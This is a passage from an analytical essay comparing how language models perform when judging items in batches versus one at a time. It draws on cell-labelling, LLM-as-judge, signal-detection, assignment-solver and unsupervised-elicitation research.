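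Batching could plausibly produce a small real gain even if the other questions contain nothing useful. Srivastava and colleagues found that a model working on a single question sometimes reached the right answer, expressed doubt about it, worked it out again and ran out of tokens before replying, which they counted as a wrong answer. In a batch, the model moved on sooner. Telling the models to think in no more than 100 tokens did not have the same effect, because they either exceeded the limit or became less accurate.

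It is unclear from this evidence whether shorter reasoning hurts performance on harder tasks. When o1 identified the participants in events described in news text, its score fell from 31.8 to 25.2 in batches of five, then rose to 33.9 in batches of fifteen, even though it reasoned least in those batches. R1's scores followed almost the same pattern, so the dip is probably not specific to o1.

These figures also suggest how much hidden reasoning o1 does in each condition, which the cell study left open. The token counts come from the companies' own systems and include hidden reasoning. On these tests, o1 used about 2,900 tokens on a single question and about 960 per question in batches of ten, or about 9,600 for the whole batch. If it treats cells the same way, it reasons less about each cell in a batch, but by the last one it can draw on over three times as much reasoning as it would for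 a single cell. However, o1 gained only about one point in batches of ten and two in batches of fifteen. Any general benefit from batching seems far too small to explain a gap of 26 points, or even 18, unless single cells are unusually likely to lead o1 into repetitive, unproductive reasoning.

### Judging quality and relevance

An essay is hard to rate out of ten without knowing what other essays are like, so when a task asks for ratings, companion items can serve as a standard of comparison. BatchEval (Yuan et al., 2024) uses this idea. A model rates several texts together over several rounds, with the batches changing between rounds, and the method averages each text's ratings. These averages agreed better with human ratings than the results of the one-at-a-time methods tested for comparison. But the method changes two things at once, since the model sees other texts and also rates each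 text repeatedly in different batches.

*Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (Korikov, Du and colleagues, 2025) lets us look at these separately. The researchers asked three models to rate, from 0 to 3, how well passages answer a search query, using a private collection of legal documents and two public collections. Each passage appeared either alone or with the 29 others found for the same query. The models rated each passage either once or 15 times. For the repeated ratings, the researchers reshuffled the batches each time and averaged the results. They scored the ratings by the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 100 when every relevant passage has a higher rating than every irrelevant one. The table gives the joint score minus the isolated score, first for one rating and then for 15.

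| Collection | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 3 | Amazon Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal documents | −2, then +4 | −4, then +4 | 0, then +9 |
| Web search (DL-19) | −2, then +6 | −3, then +10 | +2, then +20 |
| Covid research | −1, then +2 | −10, then +1 | −3, then 0 |

Showing the model the other passages usually made results slightly worse with a single rating, but nearly always improved them when 15 ratings were averaged. Averaging also improved the isolated ratings, but by less. Korikov and colleagues suggest that larger prompts make the answers vary more, so averaging helps more. A passage that appears alone gets the same prompt 15 times, and the model may make the same mistake each time. When the batch is reshuffled, a passage that looked weak after an excellent one may next appear after a poor one. Averaging varied ratings also breaks ties, which matters on a scale with only four values.

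So the sign of the gap can depend on how many times the researchers ask the model. The single-rating figures are the right comparison for the cell study, in which a batch is one prompt. They give little evidence that a reference group improves a model's judgement at the first attempt.

Companion items help even less when they must be judged by a different standard. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models check answers to medical and scientific questions against lists of criteria, such as whether an answer mentions that iron supplements can upset the stomach. The models judged each criterion in its own prompt or all of them in one. A verdict counted as correct if it matched the majority vote of three stronger models. Judging the criteria together lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. The companion items here were other criteria for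 the same answer, and knowing whether an answer mentions stomach upset does not help a model decide whether that answer gives the right dose.

The smaller judge, with 3 billion weights, also accepted more criteria as met. The larger one, with about 20 billion, changed much less.

### Two answers side by side

The smallest possible batch is a pair. A model that must choose the better of two answers is in effect assigning the labels "better" and "worse", using each label once. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that paired verdicts let the judge compare each answer with the other and agree better with human verdicts than separate scores do, but are more easily swayed by length, tone and which answer comes first.

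*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares the two methods on the same material. GPT-5 scored answers separately from 0 to 100 and also compared them in 7,000 pairs. In 3,662 of these, it had given both answers the same score although one was better by the reference standard. When it saw those answers side by side, it picked one 97.9 per cent of the time and achieved 78.5 per cent accuracy, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. This large gain covers only pairs that separate scoring had left tied, so the bias is opposite to that of Chen and colleagues' design, which could find only losses.

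*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found paired judgement less reliable in two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. When the models scored answers separately, the average difference within a pair was 0.19 and 0.36 points respectively on a ten-point scale, and neither side scored significantly higher overall. When they had to choose between the two answers, they still picked a winner, and often picked a different one when asked again.

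These results are compatible because putting two answers side by side can reveal a difference too small to show up in separate scores, but if there is no real difference, the model may report one anyway. GPT-5 could have declared a tie in its test but almost never did, so it would probably pick winners among equally good answers too. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need a standard for which answer is better, or at least need to repeat the same comparison several times.

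Close pairs also account for much of the disagreement between the two methods. *TrustJudge* (2025) describes answers that score lower than another when judged separately but win when the two are compared, and circles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It proposes a finer scale, among other remedies, because a five-point scale hides many differences. But GPT-5 produced thousands of ties on a scale of 0 to 100, which suggests that coarse scales are only part of the problem. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports widespread disagreement between separate scores and paired choices, especially on harder questions. It also tested 20 graduate students, whose choices were often inconsistent too. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the pairs that cause most of the inconsistency often matter least for the final ranking, because their answers are so close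 in quality.

A model can do better on pairs than on single answers without having the ability the test is meant to measure. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested whether models recognise their own writing. The models picked their own summary from a pair more often than chance, but did less well when they saw one summary and had to say whether they had written it. This may be because a pair makes small differences in style visible, or because a model picks the summary it likes better, which is often its own and which it can only do when it has two to choose from. Davidson and colleagues, in *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024), found no consistent self-recognition when models chose among several answers, and suggested that models pick the answer that seems best, whoever wrote it. This makes the second explanation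 plausible, so a higher score in pairs is weak evidence that a model knows its own style.

### Position and carry-over

In very large batches of long texts, an item's position can greatly affect how a model judges it. When Korikov and colleagues put 90 passages in one prompt, the models could barely tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones near the end. With 30 passages, they were much more consistent. GPT-4o's score for a single rating of the Covid passages was 63 with one passage per prompt, 64 with 30 in their original order, and 52 with 90.

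Wang and colleagues found no clear effect of position with up to 100 short texts, perhaps because labelling a sentence is easier than judging a passage against a query. Chen and colleagues reshuffled their items and found that success hardly changed. This is weaker evidence against a position effect than it seems, because a model that neglects whatever comes last would make about as many mistakes after shuffling, only on different items.

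Earlier answers can also affect later ones, because the model reads its own output as it writes. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that a brief first answer may lead to brief ones afterwards, though they did not test this separately. Similarly, a run of "true" verdicts might make another "true" more likely. If mistakes regularly led to more mistakes, they should become more frequent towards the end of a batch, but Wang and colleagues saw no such pattern. Their items were independent of one another, though, unlike the cells in CellPuzzles, where one wrong label can force another.

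### Which tasks gain, and how much is noise

A positive gap is most likely when the answers constrain one another, as with the lists of text numbers, or when the judgement is relative, as in a choice between two close answers. It can also appear when a model judging items separately tends to reason its way to giving no answer. If each item has a clear label and the batch is small, the gap is usually close to zero. Losses are typical when the questions differ from item to item, when the model must track hundreds of items, or when it is small or has had little training on batches. CellPuzzles has small batches, a single question and a one-to-one constraint, which make it about as favourable to joint judgement as a task can be, so a large positive gap there is not surprising.

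Some individual answers would change even if the model judged the same item alone again, so it is harder to tell how many change because other items are present. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had models rate each text ten times on its own, with some randomness allowed. At least one rating in five differed from the text's most frequent score. If the share is exactly one in five, two ratings of the same text will differ between 20 and 36 per cent of the time, depending on how the unusual scores are spread. A study that rated each text once alone and once in a batch could therefore find that a quarter of the ratings had changed, even if the batch had no effect.

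The joint condition needs to be repeated too, because its answers can vary more between runs. Zhang and colleagues ran every judgement five times, and in seven of eight settings the repeated verdicts agreed less when the models judged all the criteria in one prompt. A fair comparison would run each condition at least twice and count only the disagreement between conditions that goes beyond the disagreement within them. If answers differ on 15 per cent of items when researchers repeat either condition, and on 18 per cent between the two, the other items in the prompt account for only about three points. Pipal and colleagues ran each condition only once, with the tweets in one fixed order, so their data do not allow this comparison.

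## What elimination and comparison can add without new knowledge

Someone who learns nothing during the flag quiz should still score higher with all the flags on the page than with one at a time, because the other flags and the one-to-one constraint let them make fuller use of what they already know. A model can likewise show a positive joint-isolated gap even if it learns nothing from the batch.

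### Crossing off labels

Suppose a batch has N items and N labels, and the model recognises k of the items with certainty but has no information about the rest. In the joint condition, it rules out the k labels it has already used and assigns the remaining N − k at random. Each remaining item has a 1/(N − k) chance of getting its own label, so on average exactly one of the N − k guesses is right, however many items are left. Expected item accuracy is therefore (k + 1)/N for any k below N.

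In the isolated condition, the model still labels the same k items correctly. For each of the others, it guesses among all N labels and is right one time in N. Expected accuracy is k/N + (N − k)/N². With N = 10 and k = 5, this is 55 per cent, compared with 60 per cent in the joint condition.

The difference between the two formulas is k/N². With 11 labels, it is at most about 8 points, when the model knows ten of the eleven items. On batches of about 11 cells, o1's isolated accuracy was 47 per cent. That corresponds to 4.6 known cells and predicts a joint accuracy of 51 per cent, but o1 reached 73 per cent.

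Even this small gain disappears if the model also rules out the k labels it knows when it is shown one item at a time, because it then guesses among the same N − k labels in both conditions. Ruling out labels and guessing at random among the rest therefore explains very little of the result with the cells.

### Matching with partial knowledge

Models usually know something about an item without being certain. Suppose a model that sees three items separately gives each label these probabilities:

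| Item | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .50 | .40 | .10 | 2 |
| B | .60 | .30 | .10 | 1 |
| C | .45 | .15 | .40 | 3 |

If the model picks the most probable label for each item, it chooses label 1 three times and gets only B right. It would get exactly one item right whatever the true labels were, because only one item has label 1.

The one-to-one constraint leaves six possible matchings, which we can compare by multiplying the three probabilities in each. This method is correct if the labels are equally common and each item's features depend only on its own label. Giving A label 2, B label 1 and C label 3 scores .40 × .60 × .40 = .096. The next best matching, with A and B swapped, scores .060. The best matching gets all three items right, using the same table that gave one right answer out of three.

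I chose the true labels to make the example work, and the best matching would not always be right. The six products add up to .204, so if the model's probabilities are accurate, the best matching gets all three items right .096/.204, or 47 per cent, of the time. On average it gets 1.84 right, which is still much better than one.

o1's separate answers show signs of the same problem. When Fang and colleagues regrouped these answers into batches, the number of different names was on average only 57 per cent of the number of cells. Each name is right for only one cell, so this much repetition means that at least 43 per cent of the answers were wrong, and the actual figure was 53 per cent. In the joint condition, o1 almost never repeated a name.

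Avoiding repetition is not enough, though. GPT-4o's share of different names rose from 53 per cent when it judged cells one at a time to 85 per cent when it judged them jointly, but its accuracy rose by only two points. When several cells could have the same name, a model also has to work out which one the name fits best.

### Finding the best matching

A model that writes its labels in order can easily miss the best matching. If it starts with A in the table above and always takes the most probable remaining label, it gives A label 1, B label 2 and C label 3, and gets only C right. If it starts with B, the clearest case, it gets all three right.

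In the reasoning Fang and colleagues print, o1 also starts with the clearest cases. It first places a gut goblet cell and a few others with strong markers. It then works out that the remaining names must cover "exactly three T cells and two non-plasma B cells", but still gets some of these wrong.

Taking the easiest item first can also fail. Suppose two cells and two names are left. Cell D has a probability of .50 for the first name and .45 for the second, while cell E has .49 and .02. (The rest of the probability is on names the model has already used.) Taking the highest number first gives D the first name and leaves E with the second, which has only a 2 per cent chance of being right. The product of the two probabilities is .01, compared with .22 for the opposite assignment. This is one way the "forced assignment" errors in the cell study could arise. *Consensus Measures for Unstructured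 Biomedical Text Annotations* (2026) gives a similar example, in which matching two sets of annotations one by one gives a worse overall result than considering all the pairs together.

An assignment solver, an ordinary algorithm that finds the best one-to-one matching from a table of scores, avoids this problem. Checking every matching is easy with three items, but 15 items have about 1.3 trillion possible matchings. The Hungarian algorithm, the most widely known solver, finds the best one without trying them all, and its running time grows only as the cube of the number of items.

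It works by lowering the values of popular labels. In the table above, all three items have their highest value for label 1. If we divide the column for label 1 by 1.5, its values become .33, .40 and .30. Now A's highest value is for label 2, B's is for label 1 and C's is for label 3, so we can give every item its highest-value label, and no other matching can score higher. The division does not change which matching is best, because every matching uses label 1 exactly once and all six products shrink by the same factor.

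*Towards Deep Learning-Based Linear Assignment Problem Solvers for Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) sets out the full procedure, which uses costs instead of probabilities. We can take the negative logarithm of each probability as its cost, so that multiplying probabilities becomes adding costs. The solver gives each item i a number uᵢ and each label j a number vⱼ, and keeps uᵢ + vⱼ at or below the cost of pairing i with j. A complete matching uses every item and label once, so its total cost is at least the sum of all these numbers. The solver adjusts the numbers until the pairs whose cost equals uᵢ + vⱼ contain a complete matching. The total cost of that matching equals the sum, so no other matching can have a lower total.

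The solver has no information about cells or flags, so any improvement it makes to a model's isolated answers comes from the constraint and the scores alone. This makes it a useful control. Some systems already use a language model for scoring and a solver for assignment. *SPD* (2026) takes a table of scores from a language model's internal states and uses the Hungarian algorithm to turn it into a ranking, so no item is repeated or left out.

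### Comparing two items

The solver uses scores the model gave each item separately. A model that sees two items together can also compare their features directly. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, shows how much direct comparison can help.

Suppose a person judges how dark the blue is on the flags of Chad and Romania, with some random error each time. Their impressions of Romanian flags follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their impressions of Chadian flags have the same standard deviation but a higher average, d′. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) defines this number, called sensitivity, as the distance between the two averages in standard deviations.

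When the person sees one flag, they answer "Chad" if the blue looks darker than some threshold. If they have no bias, the threshold is halfway between the averages, at d′/2. They then identify either kind of flag correctly with probability Φ(d′/2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. With d′ = 1, this is 69 per cent.

When they see one flag of each kind, they can call the darker one Chad. The difference between their two impressions averages d′, and its standard deviation is √2 because it combines the errors in both. They are right with probability Φ(d′/√2), or 76 per cent when d′ = 1. Compared with judging one flag, the margin doubles from d′/2 to d′, but the random error grows by only about 41 per cent.

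This gain depends on knowing that the pair contains one flag of each kind. If someone had chosen the kind of each flag by a separate coin toss, a person with a well-placed threshold could learn nothing about the first flag from the second.

### A threshold in the wrong place

The gain is much larger if the threshold is badly placed. If the threshold is c away from the midpoint and the two kinds of flag are equally common, accuracy on single flags is the average of Φ(d′/2 + c) and Φ(d′/2 − c). A constant bias affects both flags in a pair equally, so it cancels out when the person compares them.

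| Sensitivity | Alone, threshold halfway | Alone, threshold off by 1.5 | As a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 1 | 69% | 57% | 76% |
| d′ = 2 | 84% | 65% | 92% |

This could produce a gap as large as o1's. In a hypothetical batch of ten cells made up of five pairs of very similar types, a model might always recognise which pair a cell belongs to but, when shown the cell alone, always name the more common type of the two. It would then get 50 per cent right. With both cells of a pair in view and a sensitivity of 1, it would tell them apart 76 per cent of the time. The gap would be 26 points, the same as o1's. A gap of this size therefore requires no new knowledge about either type, though the example doesn't show that o1 worked this way.

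Researchers can calculate sensitivity and threshold separately if they know how often someone answers "Chad" for Chadian flags (the hit rate H) and for Romanian ones (the false-alarm rate F). Sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F) and threshold is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where z is the inverse of Φ. Someone who answers "Chad" for 98 per cent of Chadian flags and 84 per cent of Romanian ones has a d′ of about 1 and a c of about −1.5. They can tell the flags apart to some extent, but are far too ready to say "Chad".

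Language models can have badly placed thresholds too. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked four commercial models whether German chat messages came from students or from an AI. None of them identified more than 16 per cent of the AI messages, so on an equal mix they could have got at most 58 per cent right. But Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings were higher for a random AI message than for a random human one 69 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the prompt. If the model judged the messages in pairs, one human and one AI, and its ratings stayed the same, it would pick out the AI message that often.

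For GPT-5.4-mini, the equivalent figures were 20 to 34 per cent. It tended to judge human messages as more AI-like than AI-written ones, so comparing pairs would have made it do worse than guessing. A better threshold cannot correct this reversed ordering.

A model's threshold can also shift for reasons unrelated to companion items. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applied the same measures to models' refusals of unsafe requests, and found that system prompts affect the threshold for refusing more than the ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones. The joint and isolated prompts in the cell study are worded differently, which may have contributed to the gap.

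The formulas are only a rough guide to real models. They assume that the evidence for correct answers and the evidence for wrong ones vary equally, but Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found that the evidence for correct answers varied more in all three small models he tested. He also measured sensitivity (d′) in two ways that should agree in theory, and the results differed by 1.9 on average. Sensitivity was higher when the models chose among four options than when he calculated it from the probabilities they gave their own free answers. Two of the models got nearly every four-option question right, and at that level small differences in accuracy correspond to large differences in d′.

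### Correcting the balance of labels

With more than two labels, a misplaced threshold appears as a bias towards one label, such as label 1 in the table of three items. Researchers can correct for this without knowing any true labels. *Batch Calibration* (2023) averages each label's probability over a batch of items, then divides each item's probabilities by these averages.

In the example, the averages for the three labels are .52, .28 and .20. After division, the items have these values:

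| Item | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | **1.41** | 0.50 |
| B | **1.16** | 1.06 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.87 | 0.53 | **2.00** |

Each item's highest value is now for its true label. Much like the Hungarian algorithm, the method penalises popular labels, but it sets the penalties from the averages instead of searching for ones that produce a matching, so it can still give two items the same label.

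*TriCalRAG* (2026) describes an older method, contextual calibration, which estimates the bias by giving the model inputs with no content. Batch calibration uses the real items instead, so it assumes that a label is popular because of bias. This is safe when each label belongs to exactly one item, but if nine out of ten film reviews really are positive, the method may label some of the positive ones negative. *Batch Calibration* also includes a version that lets the researcher adjust the strength of the correction.

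Nobody knows whether a model makes a similar correction internally when it reads a batch. Even a model that has the right balance of labels may not use it well. Laubrock told models what share of the texts an AI had written, then compared the change in their answers with the change an ideal observer would make. Base models, which have not been trained further to act as assistants, changed their answers too little, and most of the assistants changed theirs too much.

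### What an unlabelled batch cannot provide

Every gain so far has depended on the model having some information about which label goes with which item. If the labels are meaningless words such as "dax" and "blicket", it has none. The model may detect every difference between the items, but it has no reason to call one of them a dax rather than another, because the prompt would be the same if the meanings of the two words were swapped. All N! matchings are therefore equally likely, and the model gets one item right on average, like the blind guesser with k = 0. Its accuracy is 1/N, the same as if it had guessed the items one at a time.

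Statisticians call this label switching. In *Categorising the World into Local Climate Zones* (2023), an algorithm used experts' votes to sort satellite images into 17 classes, but it numbered the classes arbitrarily, so the researchers had to use the experts' labels to match each class to a climate zone. *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) likewise treats finding groups and matching them to their names as separate problems.

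However, if forty flags fall into two obvious groups, someone who can name the group of one flag can label the other 39. A batch can therefore make stored associations much more useful, but it can't replace them. A model that correctly labels 73 per cent of the cells in CellPuzzles, far more than chance, must have learned a good deal about which genes go with which cells.

### Why whole-batch accuracy exaggerates the gap

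The difference between the conditions looks larger in whole-batch accuracy. o1 labelled none of the 89 batches perfectly when it saw the cells separately, and 16.9 per cent of them when it saw them together. Much of this difference arises because a perfect batch requires all 11 labels to be correct, which multiplies the effect of any gain in item accuracy. If mistakes were independent, the rise of little more than half in item accuracy would make a perfect batch over a hundred times as likely, increasing its probability from .47¹¹, or about .0002, to about .03.

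o1's real joint score is also more than five times that 3 per cent. One reason is probably that some batches are easier than others, which concentrates the mistakes in the difficult ones. Another is the one-to-one constraint, which rules out batches with a single mistake. With three items, a random matching is entirely right one time in six. Three independent guesses are all right only one time in 27, although item accuracy is one third in both cases.

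The imaginary batch with five pairs of similar cells shows the same effect. Each pair is either entirely right or entirely wrong, so the model needs only five correct decisions to label all ten cells. With 76 per cent item accuracy, it gets the whole batch right 25 per cent of the time. If it made ten independent decisions with the same accuracy, that figure would be 6 per cent. When it sees the cells separately and always names the more common type, it never gets a whole batch right.

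Later results follow this pattern. On CellPuzzles and four sets of cells from patients with particular diseases, one version of Yu and colleagues' method averages 82 per cent item accuracy and 44 per cent whole-batch accuracy. If mistakes were independent, whole-batch accuracy would be about 11 per cent for batches of 11. High whole-batch accuracy is useful to a biologist who needs a complete set of labels, but it is poor evidence of a special kind of reasoning.

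### Children who choose correctly and forget

Young children also use a one-to-one rule. If a child sees a ball and an unfamiliar object and someone asks for the "dax", the child usually picks the unfamiliar object, because the ball already has a name. Psychologists call this mutual exclusivity. *Reinforcement and inference in cross-situational word learning* compares two kinds of learner who see two objects and know the word for only one of them. A learner who assumes that each object has a single name can match the new word to the other object at once, while a learner who only counts which words and objects appear together has no reason to prefer either object.

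People can choose the right object for a new word without learning the word. Horst and Samuelson (2008), in *Fast Mapping But Poor Retention by 24-Month-Old Infants*, found that two-year-olds were excellent at picking the right object but remembered very few of the names five minutes later. They remembered more when the experimenter also pointed out the object and named it. Bredemann and Vlach (2021), in *Where's the Advantage?*, found that preschool children and adults both chose by exclusion, but neither group remembered those words better than words they had matched in other ways.

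Similarly, a model that correctly names the last cell in a batch may be unable to recognise that type of cell. The comparison with children is limited, because a model's weights do not change while it answers, so it could not carry anything from the batch over to a separate prompt. But in both cases, the available options can lead to a correct choice without a lasting association between the thing and its name.

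### Elimination in language models

Neural networks do not automatically follow this rule. *Deep daxes* (2020) reports that standard networks tend to connect a new word with something familiar, even when exclusion would improve their performance. Changing how the network learned could produce exclusion, and so could having it consider the alternatives when choosing an object. The second method suggests that whether a network appears to follow the rule can depend on how it makes its choice.

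Small models trained only on text do the opposite of exclusion. In *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, Cacioli (2026) trained 45 of them on transcripts of adults talking to children. Each test text introduced two objects, such as a ball and a cup, and named one of them again, and the model then had to predict the next name. When the text had just repeated "ball", that word became more likely in 85 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the models' size and training, whereas exclusion would have made it less likely. This is a sensible prediction from the training data, because adults often repeat a noun several times to a child. The tendency was weaker in the better models but never reversed. These models are thousands of times smaller than today's assistants, so the result is only weak evidence about what today's assistants can do.

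Models that learn from pictures sometimes do better. *Visually Grounded Speech Models have a Mutual Exclusivity Bias* (2024) found consistent exclusion in a model trained on images and spoken words. *MEBench* (Thai, Stojanov and colleagues, 2025) asked six vision-language models to find a "dax" in pictures of rooms. It scored exclusion from −1, where a model always gives the new name to a familiar object, to 1, where it always gives it to the new one. The best model scored .47 with one familiar object and .05 with two, and the other five scored below zero with two. All six did better when the prompt listed the names of the objects in the picture. This is similar to giving a model a candidate set, and suggests that exclusion is easier when the model doesn't have to name the familiar objects itself.

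Earlier language models were also bad at elimination in ordinary multiple-choice questions. In *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023) asked GPT-3.5, LLaMA-2 and Falcon to find the wrong options instead of the right one. This always gave lower accuracy than choosing directly. By contrast, *POE* (2023) reports good results when a scoring method first removes the least likely options and the model then chooses among the rest.

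In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025), more recent models answered well above chance when given only the options. Their written reasoning included guesses at the missing question and observations that one option was more specific than the others. These strategies would not help much with CellPuzzles, because every name on the list is correct for one of the cells.

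Even models that can use elimination may match items less accurately in a joint prompt than a simple rule would using their separate labels. In *GEB-Bench* (2026), models had to find the story with the same abstract structure as a given scene. Every model tested both ways did worse when it saw the scene and all the stories together than when it labelled each text in a separate call and a fixed rule picked the story whose label matched the scene's. This was true even though the rule counted as wrong whenever no story matched or more than one did. The separate calls gave the models more opportunity to work on each text, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to the joint prompt. But at least on this task, the models' separate labels were enough to identify more of the right stories than the models found in the joint prompt.

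## How a model can learn a task from unlabelled items

Elimination and comparison help a model that already knows what the labels mean. If the model doesn't know, the other items in the prompt may show what the categories are and where they divide. When someone sorts flags into "plain" and "busy", a flag with four colours is plain if the others have either two colours or eight, but busy if they have either two or five. The right label depends on the other, unlabelled flags, so the person can't work it out just from what they remember about this one.

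This is the strongest case for inference from the batch, but the answer still depends partly on prior knowledge, because the person must already know that "busy" means more colours rather than fewer.

### Scoring all the labels together

When a language model reads several labelled examples followed by a new item, it tends to label the new item in the same way, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. People normally provide the correct labels for the examples, but Gadetsky and colleagues have the model label the examples itself and look for the set of labels that fits together best.

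To score a set of labels, they put the items in a row, each followed by its label, and multiply the probabilities that the model gives each label in turn:

p(y₁ | x₁) × p(y₂ | x₁, y₁, x₂) × p(y₃ | x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, x₃) × …

Suppose a model sees only one film review and gives the label "positive" a probability of .6. If the model first sees three other reviews with sensible labels, the probability might rise to .9, and if those labels are muddled, it might fall to .5. A set of labels that follows one recognisable rule therefore scores higher than a muddled set, even though nobody has told the model which labels are right.

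Each label depends only on the pairs before it, so the order of the items could affect the score. Gadetsky and colleagues therefore average over many random selections and orders of items, using 16 items at a time in their main language experiments. With one item at a time, the method is the same as labelling every item separately.

There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all. With 2,000 items and two labels, the number of sets has 603 digits. Gadetsky and colleagues therefore use two shortcuts.

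Unsupervised fine-tuning uses two versions of the model. One labels a random selection of items, each separately. The other, which never changes, calculates the joint score of those labels. Training then adjusts the first version to make labels that scored highly more likely, and the cycle repeats thousands of times. This process can end with the same label for every item, because a model that has just read fifteen "positive" labels gives a sixteenth a high probability. The researchers prevent this by adding a bonus for using all the labels about equally often.

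Unsupervised in-context learning works even with models whose weights are secret. The model first labels every item separately. It then labels each one again after reading a random selection of other items with their first-round labels, and repeats this for a few rounds.

### Large gains and small ones

Gadetsky and colleagues tested both shortcuts on 13 language tasks, using the version of Llama-3.1-8B without instruction tuning. The table shows accuracy in per cent on four of these tasks and the average for all 13. The last column shows accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning with correct labels.

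| Task | Separate answers | Unsupervised in-context learning | Unsupervised fine-tuning | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective sentence | 42.9 | 74.2 | 95.4 | 96.3 |
| Positive or negative product review | 65.5 | 96.6 | 96.1 | 96.0 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (three labels) | 34.3 | 65.9 | 72.0 | 84.7 |
| Type of question (six labels) | 42.7 | 59.0 | 61.9 | 93.7 |
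| Average of 13 tasks | 60.1 | 79.3 | 83.1 | 90.1 |

The fine-tuned model labels each test item separately, and it trained on none of them. It must therefore have learned something general from the unlabelled items that it can use without them. This is closer to induction than anything in the cell study, where the models never had to apply what they found in a batch to a cell outside it.

But the gains suggest that much of what the model learned was how to use knowledge it already had. When it labelled sentences as subjective or objective one at a time, it did worse than chance, though it probably understands the difference better than that. When it sorted questions into six types, which partly follow the conventions of the dataset's designers, accuracy was over 30 points higher with correct labels than with unlabelled items. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects,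 unsupervised in-context learning raised accuracy only from 65.0 to 66.7 per cent. Other questions can show a model what kind of answer to give, but they rarely contain the facts it lacks.

The most striking gain was on school mathematics, where Qwen2.5-Math rose from 52.2 to 91.4 per cent. A model can't learn that much mathematics from its own answers to other problems, so it must already have been able to solve most of the problems. The researchers also removed badly formatted answers before using the rest as examples, so the examples may mainly have taught the model how to present its solutions.

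These figures can't be compared directly with the gaps on the cells, because the methods use many prompts instead of one and the researchers selected the items so that each label was equally common, which may not be true of real batches. More capable models also seem to gain less. GPT-4o improved by 2.9 points when sorting photographs into 100 classes, and by 2.2 and 0.8 points on two tests of questions about images. But a Llama model with 1 billion weights fell from 68.6 to 54.3 per cent on film reviews. Correctly labelled examples also made it worse, so it probably couldn't use examples of any kind on this task.

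### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a similar method called internal coherence maximisation. It scores a set of labels by how well the model can predict each one from all the others, including those that come later in the list. This score, called mutual predictability, is the sum over all items of

log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other items and their labels).

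A set in which every label is "true" can also score well, so the method subtracts the number of contradictions between labels. For example, two different answers to the same mathematics problem can't both be true, nor can "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". The full score is α × mutual predictability − contradictions, where α sets the weight of mutual predictability relative to contradictions.

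The search starts with eight items that have random labels. At each step it picks an item, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model given the other labelled items, and repairs any contradictions this causes. It keeps the change if the full score rises, and if the score falls by d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on. The search can therefore accept a worse set of labels early on as a step towards a better one, but it rarely does so later. Even when all eight starting labels were wrong, the final accuracy fell only moderately, because the search can return to an item and change its label.

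Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on the resulting labels. These models judged solutions to mathematics problems with 77.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 78.1 per cent for models trained on correct labels. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9 and 92.0 per cent. When choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, models trained on the method's labels reached 68.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 65.5 per cent for models trained on human annotators' labels.

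The model did no better than guessing on a task designed to make it fail. The researchers generated pairs of poems in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun, and counted that poem as the better one. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. Its failure is unsurprising, since nothing in the prompt suggested that mentioning the sun made a poem better. But a model that forms categories from whatever regularity it finds in a batch could have noticed that one poem in every pair mentions the sun and sorted the poems that way. Its labels would then have been almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong. Accuracy near 50 per cent suggests that the model kept to its existing idea of a good poem, although this was only one task.

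### Four statements and two coherent labellings

Wen and colleagues illustrate their score with four statements, each of which is true or false:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (cheating on automatic checks of a program) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

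The four statements can be labelled true or false in 16 ways. Statements 1 and 2 can't both be true, nor can 3 and 4. If exactly one of each pair must be true, only four labellings remain. Suppose a model has learned that honesty and correct code belong together, but hasn't learned the word "harmless". Here are the mutual predictability scores it might give, next to those of a model that has learned the word. The probabilities are invented and the logarithms are natural. Higher scores (closer to zero) are better.

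| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Word unknown | Word known |
|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | −0.42 | −0.12 |
| True, false, true, false | −0.42 | −2.04 |
| False, true, true, false | −2.77 | −2.77 |
| True, false, false, true | −2.77 | −2.77 |

In the first two rows, the first model can predict each label from the other three with a probability of .9, and 4 × log .9 is −0.42. In the last two rows, the other labels conflict, so each probability is only .5. The batch rules out the mixed labellings but leaves the right labelling tied with its exact opposite. The second model breaks the tie because it gives each right label a probability of .97 and each opposite label only .6. More statements of the same kind would not help the first model, for the same reason that no number of unlabelled items can reveal which is a dax and which is a blicket.

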